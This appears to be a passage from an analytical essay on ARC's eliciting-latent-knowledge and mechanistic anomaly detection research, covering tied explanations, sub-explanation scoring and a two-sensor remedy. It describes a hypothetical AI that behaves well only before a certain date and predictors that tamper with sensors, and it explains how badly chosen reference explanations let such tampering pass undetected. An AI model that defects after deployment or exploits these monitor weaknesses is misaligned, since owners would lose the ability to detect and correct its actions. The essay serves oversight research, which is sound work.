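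Suppose again that a thief covers the lens and alters the timestamps. This time the predictor has three explanations: one with a variable for the lens, one with a variable for the timestamps, and one with both. The following table shows the degree of knowledge for three choices of weights.

| Weights (lens, timestamps, both) | Lens covered | Timestamps wrong | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
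| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 1 |

With equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, the predictor knows that the lens is covered and knows that the timestamps are wrong, but not that both are true. At a threshold of 0.7, it knows neither. With the second set of weights, it knows only about the timestamps at either threshold, and with the third, it knows only about the lens. With any of these weights and at any threshold, it knows that the thief did at least one of the two, because all three explanations support that.

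The second set of weights could arise by accident. If someone lists the timestamp explanation twice, under two labels, and gives each of the four entries a weight of 1/4, that explanation gets half the total weight. To prevent this, we should assign weights to different ways of grouping the inputs rather than to wordings.

The third set would be reasonable if the explanations nearly tied. Suppose the lens explanation is one bit shorter than the timestamp explanation, which is one bit shorter than the explanation with both. If each extra bit halves the weight, the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1. When lengths differ this little, weighting the explanations is better than simply choosing the shortest, but the weights still depend on an arbitrary choice of language for measuring length.

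We might hope that experiments would eventually correct poor weights. In Bayesian statistics, evidence changes the relative weight of two hypotheses like this:

*new ratio of weights = old ratio × (probability of the evidence under E₁ ÷ probability of the evidence under E₂)*

If two explanations predict every possible test result equally well, their likelihood ratio is always 1, so evidence never changes the ratio of their weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the Bayesian approach partly because it makes such ambiguity visible by leaving the weight spread over explanations that the evidence cannot separate. The degree of knowledge in these ties therefore always depends on the weights we started with.

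A degree of 0.67 for "the lens is covered" means that 67% of the weight falls on explanations in which the predictor knows that the lens is covered. It can also mean that *we* are 67% confident that the predictor knows this, but only if one of the explanations is correct and we don't know which. If there is no fact about which is correct, the degree measures only the share of the weight. It is easy to misread the degree as the predictor's own confidence that the lens is covered, which it does not measure in either case.

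### Merging explanations

We could also combine the explanations into one that has all their variables. The merged explanation distinguishes two inputs if at least one of the originals does. Its group for an input *x* therefore contains only the inputs that appear in every original group:

*G(merged, x) = the inputs that belong to G(E, x) for every E in B*

In the two-switch example, intersecting the two explanations' groups separates all four inputs, which neither explanation does alone. Explanation 1 puts input 10 in the group {01, 10} and Explanation 2 puts it in {10}, so only 10 is in both.

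Merging also solves the problem that knowledge from tied explanations does not combine. If one explanation supports "the lens is covered" and another supports "the timestamps are wrong", the merged explanation supports both together.

Epistemic logic, the formal study of reasoning about knowledge, has matching concepts for groups of people. Suppose Ann knows only that the thief is Smith or Jones, and Ben knows only that the thief is Smith or Brown. Together they could work out that it was Smith.

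| Concept in epistemic logic | What it requires | In the example | Rule for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows P | P is true in every case that any member considers possible | The thief is Smith, Jones or Brown | Every-explanation rule |
| Someone knows P | P is true in every case that some one member considers possible | The thief is Smith or Jones | Any-explanation rule |
| The group has distributed knowledge of P | P is true in every case that all the members consider possible | The thief is Smith | Merging |

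Whatever everyone knows, someone knows, and whatever someone knows is distributed knowledge. Merging is therefore the most generous of the three rules.

However, Ann and Ben both exist, and each has the information we attribute to them. Rival explanations are more like two biographies of the same person. If one says she spoke only French and the other says only German, we shouldn't conclude that she was bilingual.

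Merging is appropriate only if the network has both mechanisms, which we can test by intervention. In the network with separate neurons for OR, AND, "only *a*" and "only *b*", we can switch off one pair and leave the other pair working, so both mechanisms are there and the merged explanation describes the network correctly.

In the network with three hidden neurons, we cannot do this. The four quantities always satisfy the equation

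*OR = AND + "only a" + "only b"*

because both sides equal *h₁ + h₂ − h₃*. If we hold "only *a*", "only *b*" and AND fixed, we can't change OR. A merged explanation with two independent mechanisms would wrongly predict that we can. It would be right about which inputs the neurons distinguish but wrong about how the network produces its output.

We can repair the merged explanation by dropping one of the four variables, since the equation lets us calculate it from the other three. The result is accurate but more detailed than either original. If we keep merging explanations, we eventually describe every activation in the network. Sun and Toneva call this the trivial interpretation, because every circuit is an interpretation of itself. It supports every claim whose truth the activations determine, so it attributes to the network all the information the network has not discarded, including information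 the network doesn't use.

### Heuristic estimators

ARC's work on heuristic arguments suggests a different way to merge explanations. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, introduce the *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity by taking into account all the arguments it is given. By default it treats two quantities as independent, and it revises its estimate when given an argument that they are connected.

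For example, suppose one alarm sounds when conditions *x*, *y* and *p* all hold, and another sounds when *x*, *y* and *q* all hold. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, so each alarm sounds one eighth of the time. Both sound when all four conditions hold, which happens one sixteenth of the time.

| Arguments the estimator has | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 |
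| Both alarms depend on *x* | 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32 |
| Both alarms depend on *y* | 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32 |
| Both arguments | 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16 |

The correct answer is 1/16, which neither argument gives alone. Averaging their estimates would give 1/32, so merging arguments is different from weighting them.

The arguments can work together because each describes one connection without ruling out others. We could treat rival explanations similarly. "The output is OR minus AND" and "the output is 'only *a*' plus 'only *b*'" are both true of the network with three hidden neurons. They conflict only if we assume each is complete, and a heuristic estimator could accept both equations without that assumption.

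Nobody has yet found a satisfactory heuristic estimator. Christiano and colleagues ask whether one exists that captures the intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence without accepting spurious arguments. ARC's follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), explores the additional requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, an estimator that can predict that its estimate is probably too low should already have given a higher one.

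Even a perfect estimator would not by itself determine what a model knows, because it only outputs a number. Two sets of arguments could lead to the same estimate of how often the forecast shows a safe diamond, even if only one set mentions a variable for the theft. We would still need to decide which arguments count towards the model's knowledge.

### Accepting indeterminacy

All these methods try to get a definite answer out of a tie, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks there may be none. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he counts a pattern in some data as real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every data point, even if it has to allow for some errors. Two people can then find different patterns in the same data. One might describe a simple pattern with many exceptions, and the other a more complicated pattern with fewer. Both could make money by betting on what comes next,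 although they would disagree about which parts of the data are pattern and which are noise.

Dennett applies this to beliefs. Two interpretations of a person's behaviour might both predict it well but attribute substantially different beliefs to the person. He holds that there need be no deeper fact that makes one set the real one. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the network with three hidden neurons knows, on input 10, that switch *a* is on.

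Looking inside the network doesn't settle which explanation is correct, even though it is much easier than looking inside a person. We already know everything about the inside of this network: its weights, its activations on all four inputs, and the result of every interchange intervention on either explanation's variables. If there is a further fact about which explanation is correct, it has no effect on any of these.

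Realists expect a single correct explanation, a view Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend in their earlier paper on the philosophy of interpretability. They hold that a model's behaviour has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures the model has learned, which they call its *ur-explanation*. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. This requires the researcher's explanation not only to give the same outputs as the network but also to have intermediate states that match the network's activations at each layer.

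They support this with a version of the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend the truth of successful scientific theories. They argue that neural networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their internal structures didn't roughly correspond to structures in the world. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation accurately predicts a network's activations, including under interventions, it would be a miracle if it didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

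This is a reason to trust a successful explanation, but a weaker reason to think that only one explanation is correct. When two rivals are equally successful, it supports both equally, and they can't both be the complete account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the related point that even if a network implements one true algorithm, a realist who wants to recover it needs evidence that singles it out.

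A realist could reply that neither explanation of the switches is faithful enough. Explanation 1 cannot predict the values of *h₁* and *h₂* on input 10, because its variables have the same values on 10 as on 01. Explanation 2 cannot predict any of the three neurons' values on input 11, because its variables have the same values on 11 as on 00. An explanation with three variables can predict them all, and it supports the positions of both switches. This seems the best answer for such a small network. But if matching the activations were all that mattered, the best explanation of any network would be a complete record of its computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject such records as poor explanations that are neither concise nor illuminating. If we give up some accuracy about the activations for a shorter explanation, ties can occur again.

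### Judging explanations by their use

On a pragmatic view, ties between explanations don't matter as long as the explanations help us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare tied explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which they say posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They also cite a dispute about a method for finding variables in language models. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanation still let researchers predict and manipulate the model, which was what they wanted it for.

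We can use either explanation of the switches to turn off the output on input 10, by setting OR to 0 or by setting "only *a*" to 0. But only Explanation 2 helps us find out which switch is on. For someone trying to elicit what a network knows, the useful explanation is the one that answers the question. Choosing this way amounts to using the any-explanation rule, which attributes too much knowledge to the network when a far-fetched explanation happens to offer an answer.

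Joshi and colleagues object more broadly that success on a test task matters only if the test rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail in the cases we care about. They cite classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features, which worked on their training data but failed on data of a different kind.

In the vault example, these are the cases that differ most from ordinary footage. Interpreting a variable as "the diamond" is as useful as interpreting it as "any diamond-like object" until someone brings in a convincing fake. The owner then has to decide whether the explanation that worked on ordinary footage still applies.

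## Comparing new behaviour with a fixed reference explanation

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to make that decision. Researchers first explain why the predictor so often forecasts a safe-looking diamond on trusted data, where they are confident that nobody has tampered with anything. They then hold this reference explanation fixed. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond on a new input, they check whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast.

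The earlier rules test whether the model knows that the diamond is safe, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether the diamond appears safe for the same reason as it does on trusted data. This check doesn't require finding a variable that means "diamond" or listing the claims that an explanation supports. The Alignment Research Center wants explanations specific enough to distinguish a real scene from a doctored camera, but does not require them to be short or comprehensible to people.

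### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual measurements. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who worked on the method at ARC, gives the example of a factory that cannot define a bad widget but knows that most of its widgets are good. The factory can measure every widget and reject any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This approach would not catch a well-made fake diamond, because it looks the same as the real one on every camera. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead looks for anomalies in how the network arrives at its output.

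A network can process an unusual input with its usual mechanism. For example, a network that has learned to add may receive larger numbers than it has ever seen and add them in the same way as before. Xu would not want to flag this case.

An ordinary-looking input can also trigger a new mechanism. Suppose an AI's training ends on day 40, and the AI checks the date before every decision and behaves well only before day 50. A good explanation of its behaviour in training has to mention that the check always gave the same result. On day 50, that part of the explanation no longer holds. Xu hopes researchers could flag a decision made that day for this reason alone, without knowing what the AI was about to do.

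### The 2022 formulation

Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center in 2022, stated the general problem in terms of three things:

- A function *f* that assigns a number to each input. It combines the network with some property of its output. For the vault, *f(x)* could be 1 if the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond on *x*, and 0 otherwise.
- A training set *D*, on which *f* varies around its mean, *E[f]*.
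- A new input, *x\**.

The task is to find how much of the deviation *f(x\*) − E[f]* comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new ones:

*share due to the usual reasons = (part of the deviation that the usual reasons account for) ÷ (f(x\*) − E[f])*

For example, if the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond on 60% of *D*, the mean of *f* is 0.6, and a new input with *f(x\*)* = 1 deviates from it by 0.4. If the usual reasons would have raised *f* only from 0.6 to 0.7 on this input, they account for a quarter of the deviation.

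The formulation does not define "account for", because that would require a definition of an explanation, which is still missing. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. But the intended answer is clear in many cases. For the predictor that simulates physics, the reference explanation is that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes. If the thief covers the lens, light from the diamond no longer reaches the camera.

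Even an atom-for-atom copy of the diamond would not fit the explanation. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas in the theft a very large disturbance happens to leave an identical arrangement behind. ARC thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason, and suggests that we could define "not stealing the diamond" as the diamond appearing on camera for that reason.

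### Leaving out reasons that might be bad

The simplest test, checking whether the reference explanation covers the new input, could miss tampering because the reference explanation may itself include it. Even if nobody tampered with the sensors in *D*, there may have been a small chance of it, so a full explanation of why the diamond tends to look safe would include tampering as a possible reason.

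Researchers could delete the bad reasons if they knew which ones they were. ARC assumes that they don't know, but that they prepared *D* carefully enough to be sure that bad reasons explain very little of it. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Find an explanation of why the predictor often forecasts a safe-looking diamond on *D*.
2. Choose a number *ε* that is larger than the share of this behaviour due to bad reasons.
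3. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning every selection of some of the explanation's mechanisms. Call a sub-explanation *plausibly good* if it explains at least 1 − *ε* of the behaviour on *D*.
4. Give the new input the lowest score that any plausibly good sub-explanation gives it:

*score(x) = the minimum, over all plausibly good S, of the share of the behaviour on x that S explains*

If the score is low, researchers flag the input. An owner using the predictor to choose a plan would reject any plan with a low score.

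ARC illustrates the procedure with a simplified case in which the reasons never overlap, so each safe-looking forecast on *D* has exactly one. Suppose there are four reasons, with probabilities 0.60, 0.385, 0.010 and 0.005, and *ε* is 0.02. A plausibly good sub-explanation must then account for at least 0.98 of the behaviour. Without Reason 1 the most it could reach is 0.40, and without Reason 2 the most is 0.615, so it must include both. Reasons 3 and 4 are optional. That leaves four plausibly good sub-explanations:

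| Reasons included | Share of behaviour on *D* | Share explained if the input is due to Reason 2 | Share explained if the input is due to Reason 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.985 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.990 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score (minimum)** | | **1** | **0** |

If the model's behaviour on an input is due wholly to Reason 2, the input scores 1 and passes. If the behaviour is due wholly to Reason 3, the input scores 0, so researchers flag it. If each reason accounts for half of the behaviour, the input scores 0.5.

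Reason 3 might be tampering or a guard dog that occasionally scares off a thief. The score is the same in both cases because the procedure uses only how common a reason is on *D* and has no information about whether it is harmless.

If bad reasons explain less than *ε* of the behaviour on *D*, this caution guarantees that an input's score is never higher than the share of the behaviour on that input that good reasons explain. The good reasons together then explain more than 1 − *ε* of the behaviour on *D*, so the set of all the good reasons is one of the plausibly good sub-explanations. An input whose behaviour is due wholly to bad reasons scores 0, because that set explains none of it. The guarantee holds even if researchers don't know which sub-explanation is the set of good reasons.

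The guarantee depends on choosing *ε* correctly. Suppose Reason 4 is tampering and the other three are harmless. With *ε* at 0.02, the procedure catches the tampering but also flags every input due to Reason 3. With *ε* at 0.007, a sub-explanation must reach 0.993, which is impossible without Reason 3. Inputs due to Reason 3, such as the guard dog, therefore pass, and the procedure still catches the tampering. With *ε* at 0.004, no reason is optional, so the tampering passes too. Researchers therefore want the smallest *ε* that isn't below the true share of bad reasons, which they have to estimate.

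Some false alarms can remain even on ordinary inputs. ARC imagines a billion equally common reasons for the diamond to look safe and an *ε* of one in a billion. A plausibly good sub-explanation can then omit any single reason, so every input where the diamond looks safe for only one reason scores 0. One remedy is to make *ε* smaller. Another is to have the AI propose a range of plans whose reasons are about as varied as those on *D*, and then to judge the plans together, because a sub-explanation that omits one reason in a billion still explains almost all of the plans.

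Researchers also have to restrict what counts as a sub-explanation. ARC compares choosing a sub-explanation to picking terms from a sum, rather than deciding case by case which inputs to cover. If we could leave out any single input, we could always leave out the one we were testing, and no input would pass. A separate difficulty is how much the scores depend on the way researchers divide an explanation into reasons.

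### The every-explanation rule inside one explanation

An input gets the top score only if every plausibly good sub-explanation covers it completely. One that leaves the input out is enough to flag it, however many others cover it. This applies the every-explanation rule to the parts of a single explanation instead of to several tied explanations.

An objection from the researcher Ramana Kumar shows why the procedure needs this requirement. In a discussion of the Alignment Research Center's proposal, he pointed out that the same mechanistic explanation might account for the predictor's outputs both on trusted data and on an input where the diamond is gone. The explanation could describe circuits that do something like track a lasting object on *D*, but that a thief could exploit.

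Christiano replied that some explanations can cover both the trusted data and the theft, as long as another covers the trusted data but not the theft. The proposal is to be "robust over all subsets" of the explanation that account for the training behaviour. He doubted that Kumar's case was possible and asked for a concrete description of what would be happening in the vault and inside the network.

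The AI that checks the date shows how such a subset might work. The full explanation of its good behaviour could include the check and both possible results. A smaller explanation replaces the check with the constant answer "before day 50". This changes nothing on *D*, so the smaller explanation is plausibly good. On day 50 it wrongly implies that the AI will behave as usual, so researchers flag the AI's decision as one it cannot explain.

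Christiano describes both finding an explanation and finding a sub-explanation that omits the new input as problems in NP, which means that a proposed answer can be checked quickly. If an input is flagged, the sub-explanation that fails to cover it is the evidence. A pass is harder to establish, because it requires that no such sub-explanation exists. This is easy to check when the reasons don't overlap, since an input due to one reason passes exactly when that reason's share of the behaviour is greater than *ε*. With realistic explanations, a search may miss a sub-explanation that does exist.

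As with the tied explanations, each additional plausibly good sub-explanation can lower an input's score but never raise it. Here, however, a contrived sub-explanation only causes a false alarm and an unnecessary inspection, rather than hiding the model's knowledge of a theft.

The sub-explanations also differ from rival explanations in that they are compatible with each other. Reasons 1 and 2 can both be real mechanisms in the same predictor, and the full explanation includes both. Christiano mentions a stricter version that would require all explanations of the behaviour on *D* to agree, if this could be done without too many false alarms.

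### Novel but sound defences

False alarms are more serious when the AI does something new. ARC describes three ways for the diamond to look safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries and a clever defence stops them, or someone tampers with the sensors. If *D* contains no attempted thefts, the first explains almost all of the diamond's apparent safety in *D*. A plausibly good sub-explanation can then omit both the defence and the tampering, so both score 0 and the method would reject both, however good the defence is.

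*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, gives an extreme example. A thief sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason that never occurs in the trusted data.

False alarms may be acceptable if such events are rare and the owner has time to investigate them. Xu describes a process in which people inspect each flagged case and add its mechanism to an approved list if they find it harmless. But inspection may be too slow during a robbery, and it cannot settle cases in which people cannot tell whether the diamond is real.

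The phrase "the normal reason" covers too much. Xu's summary is that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, which is that a diamond is in front of the camera, but can be in the vault for any reason. A commenter on ARC's proposal raised a similar problem with asking an AI for a new cancer drug, since no trusted data could show a patient recovering because of that drug. Christiano replied that we want the patient to appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but not to remain healthy for the normal reason.

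We cannot separate these two requirements with only one sensor. The defence affects whether the diamond is safe, which affects the camera image, but we cannot tell from the image where in this causal chain "the diamond is safe" lies.

### Locating the diamond with two sensors

ARC's proposed remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If no thief comes, or if a defence succeeds, the normal camera image and the normal pressure reading have a common cause, which is that the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with the camera and the plate separately, the two readings do not share that cause.

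To turn this into a test, we can look at why the sensors agree. Xu supposes that the diamond is present half the time in training, so that each sensor gives a positive reading half the time. If the readings were independent, both would be positive 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. In fact both are positive 50% of the time, because the diamond causes both. The difference is the *covariance* of the two readings:

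*Cov(camera, plate) = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25*

If the readings depend only on whether the diamond is present, this equals the *variance* of the diamond's presence, which is also 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So changes in whether the diamond is present explain all of the agreement. Sensors may also malfunction, but if each gives a false reading one time in a thousand, independently of the other, both do so only one time in a million. An explanation could ignore these double malfunctions and still account for almost everything on *D*.

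The modified procedure therefore applies two requirements to a sub-explanation:

- It must explain at least 1 − *ε* of the cases on *D* in which both sensors give a positive reading.
- It must explain the camera reading and the plate reading *separately* on the new input.

Among the sub-explanations that meet both requirements, we look for the one that explains the least about why both readings are positive *together* on the new input.

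Suppose the AI has used a new defence. A sub-explanation that explains each reading must include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety and the links from the diamond's safety to each sensor. To explain *D*, it must also include the link from variation in the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors. A sub-explanation with all these links must also explain the joint reading, so the defence passes.

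Suppose a thief has tampered with both sensors. The sub-explanation must include the links from tampering to the camera and to the plate. But it can omit the link from variation in tampering to agreement between the sensors, because tampering explains almost none of the agreement on *D*. The sub-explanation then explains each reading but not the joint reading, so researchers flag the input.

The remedy depends on a kind of reasoning that can explain why the camera reading is positive and why the plate reading is positive without explaining why both are. This sounds absurd because in ordinary logic the third follows from the other two. But it is possible in weaker reasoning, like that of ARC's heuristic estimators, which treat quantities as independent by default. Explaining *D* requires an argument that connects the sensors through the diamond, whereas an argument that connects them through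 tampering is optional.

Xu illustrates what this would achieve with five levers, each of which costs a dollar to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops a robber. The fourth makes one sensor read positive, and the fifth does the same for the other. No robber came in training. A search for the cheapest way to make both sensors read positive would choose the two tampering levers, for two dollars. The original procedure would reject both the tampering and the wall as new, while the modified one would reject the tampering but accept the wall.

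Filan objected that tampering might also have a common cause, because the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond and a capable AI usually gets what it wants. Xu replied that the explanation must also describe how the AI altered each sensor, since wanting a result is not enough to produce it. He was not sure how accurate this answer was.

The remedy also ties the meaning of "the diamond is safe" to the sensors used on *D*. If the owner adds a sixth camera to a system with five, Xu expects the AI to ignore the new camera until someone collects new trusted data with all six. ARC thought the approach was plausible for simple explanations that track means, variances and covariances through a network, but postponed work on it until ARC had a better account of explanation.

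### What the result shows about knowledge

A flag shows only that some plausibly good sub-explanation does not cover the new input. The reason might be a guard dog or a new kind of wall rather than a missing diamond. Even if the diamond is gone, the flag does not show that the model *knows* this. The predictor might contain an excellent variable for tampering, or its forecast might look normal through a coincidence that no variable represents. To find out, researchers would have to examine the mechanism responsible, which again raises the question of what its variables mean.

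A pass supports a conclusion about what the model does not know. In his reply to Alignment Research Center critics, Christiano states the assumption that if every small heuristic argument that explains the model's behaviour in training also applies to the new input, the model does not know that anything strange is happening. This is weaker than saying that the model knows the diamond is safe. For example, a crude predictor might just copy the last frame it saw. If a thief swaps in a perfect fake, the predictor still forecasts a diamond by copying, as it did on the trusted data, so the input passes. The predictor does not know about the theft, but it cannot know that the diamond is safe either, because the diamond is gone.

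A crude predictor like this would forecast most tampering inaccurately, so an owner would have little reason to rely on it. A more worrying predictor would forecast the results of tampering accurately but have no internal difference for a test to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for an analogy in number theory. To apply the Fermat test to a number *n*, we pick a smaller number *a* and check whether *aⁿ* leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, and almost every number that passes is prime. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

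The calculation gives the same result for primes and Carmichael numbers without determining which kind the number is. A predictor could similarly predict that the diamond will look safe both when it is safe and when someone has tampered with the sensors, without computing which is the case. If there were no efficient way to tell the two cases apart, the predictor would, in a sense, not know about the tampering. A pass would then be correct about the model's knowledge, but the owner would still lose the diamond. ARC accepts that we might not call this a failure to elicit knowledge, but wants to avoid it either way.

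Mathematicians have found efficient primality tests that correctly reject Carmichael numbers. In every case ARC knew of where two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same output, there was also a known efficient test to tell them apart. The post's author still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

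## Whether a fixed reference explanation removes the need for uniqueness

Mechanistic anomaly detection judges new behaviour against a single explanation, so it may seem to avoid the problem of ties altogether. The argument runs as follows:

1. The test needs only some adequate explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted data.
2. Researchers can hold that explanation fixed.
3. Once they have done so and chosen *ε*, the verdict on a new input depends on that explanation alone.
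4. Therefore the test does not need a unique best explanation.

If this is right, the test would work whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description of a network or accept several valid ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still lists that question as open.

### What the argument gets right

With the reference and *ε* fixed, an input's score is the minimum of a fixed set of numbers. Anyone who calculates it correctly will get the same answer, without having to check whether some other explanation is just as good.

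The reference explanation can also be far from the best one. *Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, 2022) applies ARC's method to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change step by step under simple rules. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The paper imagines scientists who don't know the rules and have two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, that each report whether a single cell is alive. If sensors A and B each fire on 0.1% of timesteps, independently, then B should fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps. Suppose this happens on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. The scientists train a model that reproduces these readings and then look inside it for the reason.

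Christiano supposes that the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and runs the game. His explanation is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, that the path ahead is usually empty, and that the glider then crosses A and, 100 steps later, B. This predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of timesteps, less than half the true rate, partly because it leaves out gliders that form after the start. The scientists can still use it to sort many new cases by checking whether the five cells appeared and whether the path was clear.

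ARC once hoped to rely on the simplest argument that captures most of the effect, expecting it to leave out rare causes. Christiano reports that this does not always work. ARC replaced this approach with taking the minimum over sub-explanations, so the method no longer needs to identify a simplest explanation.

### Dividing one reason into fifty

If the verdict depends on the reference alone, a different reference may give a different verdict. In the earlier example with four reasons, Reason 2 accounted for 0.385 of the safe-looking forecasts, and with *ε* at 0.02 an input due to Reason 2 scored 1. Suppose Reason 2 is that a guard sends a thief away, and that 50 guards take equal turns. Another explanation of the same behaviour lists a separate mechanism for each guard, with a share of

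*0.385 ÷ 50 = 0.0077*

A sub-explanation that omits any one guard still explains 0.9923 of the behaviour, more than the required 0.98. So an input due to any one guard scores 0, and researchers flag it. With the same predictor, data and *ε*, researchers would flag 40% of the safe-looking forecasts in the trusted data under the new reference, compared with 1.5% (those due to Reasons 3 and 4) under the original.

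The change is also abrupt. If we divide Reason 2 into 19 equal parts, each has a share of about 0.0203, which is too large to omit, and every part passes, but with 20 parts each has a share of 0.01925 and every part fails.

ARC's case of a billion kinds of object permanence has the same structure, and ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable. Lowering *ε* to 0.007 would let all 50 guards pass. But they would fail again if the reference had 60 parts, and researchers cannot lower *ε* below the true share of bad reasons.

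ARC's other remedy, judging many plans together, works better. Suppose the AI proposes a large batch of plans that rely on the guards equally often. A plausibly good sub-explanation can omit at most two of the 50, so the batch scores 0.96. However finely we divide Reason 2, a sub-explanation can omit at most 0.02 of the 0.385, or about 5%, so the score cannot fall much below 0.95. The drawback is that a single bad plan can go unnoticed, because a batch of a hundred plans in which one involves tampering would score about the same as a batch with none.

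ARC requires that choosing a sub-explanation be like picking terms from a sum. This allows the list of guards, because 0.385 can be written as one term or as 50 terms of 0.0077. The requirement restricts how we select from a list of reasons but does little to restrict how we write the list.

It is often unclear how long the list should be. For example, a language model asked whether at least one of two propositions is true may answer "yes" because it thinks the first is true or because it thinks the second is. The Alignment Research Center includes this pair among the mechanisms it would like detectors to tell apart. Someone studying how the model reasons would count these as two reasons, but someone who only wants to know whether the answer is honest could count them as one.

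### Merging a good reason with a bad one

A reference can also divide the behaviour too coarsely. Suppose Reason 4, with a share of 0.005, is that a thief leaves a convincing fake. A coarser explanation might merge Reasons 2 and 4 into a single reason, that a thief comes in and afterwards there is a diamond-like object on the pedestal. This merged reason has a share of 0.39. The rest of the explanation accounts for only 0.61 of the behaviour, so every plausibly good sub-explanation must include the merged reason, and an input due to a fake now scores 1.

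| Reference | Score if due to one guard | Score if due to a fake |
|---|---|---|
| All guards as one reason, fakes as another | 1 | 0 |
| Each guard as a separate reason, fakes as another | 0 | 0 |
| Guards and fakes as one reason | 1 | 1 |

All three reference explanations cover the same behaviour on the trusted data, and the last is the shortest. But the procedure's guarantee against bad reasons holds only if the good reasons form a sub-explanation of their own. Dividing reasons more finely keeps the guarantee and can only add false alarms. If the reference merges good reasons with bad ones, the guarantee no longer holds, and the owner may lose the diamond.

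This strengthens Kumar's objection. Christiano's reply relied on another explanation that leaves out the theft, but if researchers have fixed the coarse explanation as the reference, having a finer one doesn't help.

In the comments on the glider post, Kumar asked how the scientists could notice that an area has few live cells when they see only sensor readings. Christiano answered that they would develop a notion of how "active" a region is, because active regions tend to stay active and make nearby sensors fire more often. An argument about the model's internal workings could explain the same regularities and also distinguish one active region containing both sensors from two separate active regions, one around each sensor. The scientists' description cannot be tied directly to live cells, so if they used it as the reference, they might treat these two cases alike.

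### Which divisions count

Some divisions are plainly artificial. Take any new input and find a property X that is true of it but rare in the trusted data, such as a particular combination of live and dead cells far from the glider. We can then split the argument about gliders in two:

- Sometimes X is true, and a glider travels from A to B.
- Sometimes X is false, and a glider travels from A to B.

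The part where X is false explains almost all of the trusted data but not the new input. We can find such a property for any input, so Christiano concludes that a method allowing these splits would flag every input.

He suggests two ways to prevent this. One is to start from a single argument that never mentions X and consider only its subsets. If researchers fix that argument in advance, they can't tailor its division to the input under test, which is a strong reason to do so. But they still have to choose which argument to start from, and the one they choose may already have 50 parts.

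His other suggestion is more useful here. If an argument includes the premise that X is false but doesn't depend on it, we could count the argument as also covering inputs where X is true. Suppose the predictor processes all guards in the same way. The argument about one guard then works for any other, so omitting a guard from the list does not leave his shifts unexplained, and dividing Reason 2 into 50 parts makes no difference. But if the predictor has a separate circuit for each guard, the 50 parts match how it actually works. The finer reference is then more accurate, but it raises a false alarm on every guard.

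To apply this suggestion, researchers need to know where one mechanism ends and another begins. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about anomaly detection in general. Researchers may not need a deep description of each mechanism, but they do need to be confident about what counts as one. The survey notes that the current method of breaking activations into features shows which features are active, but that the weights implement the mechanisms.

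In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's proposal, Christiano asked for a general method to apply when an argument treats two cases separately. The method would find either an efficient test that tells the cases apart or an improved argument that unifies them. This would sort our examples sensibly, because an argument that treats all guards alike would unify 50 identical mechanisms, and an efficient test for fakes would keep fakes separate from guards. Nobody has shown that such a method exists.

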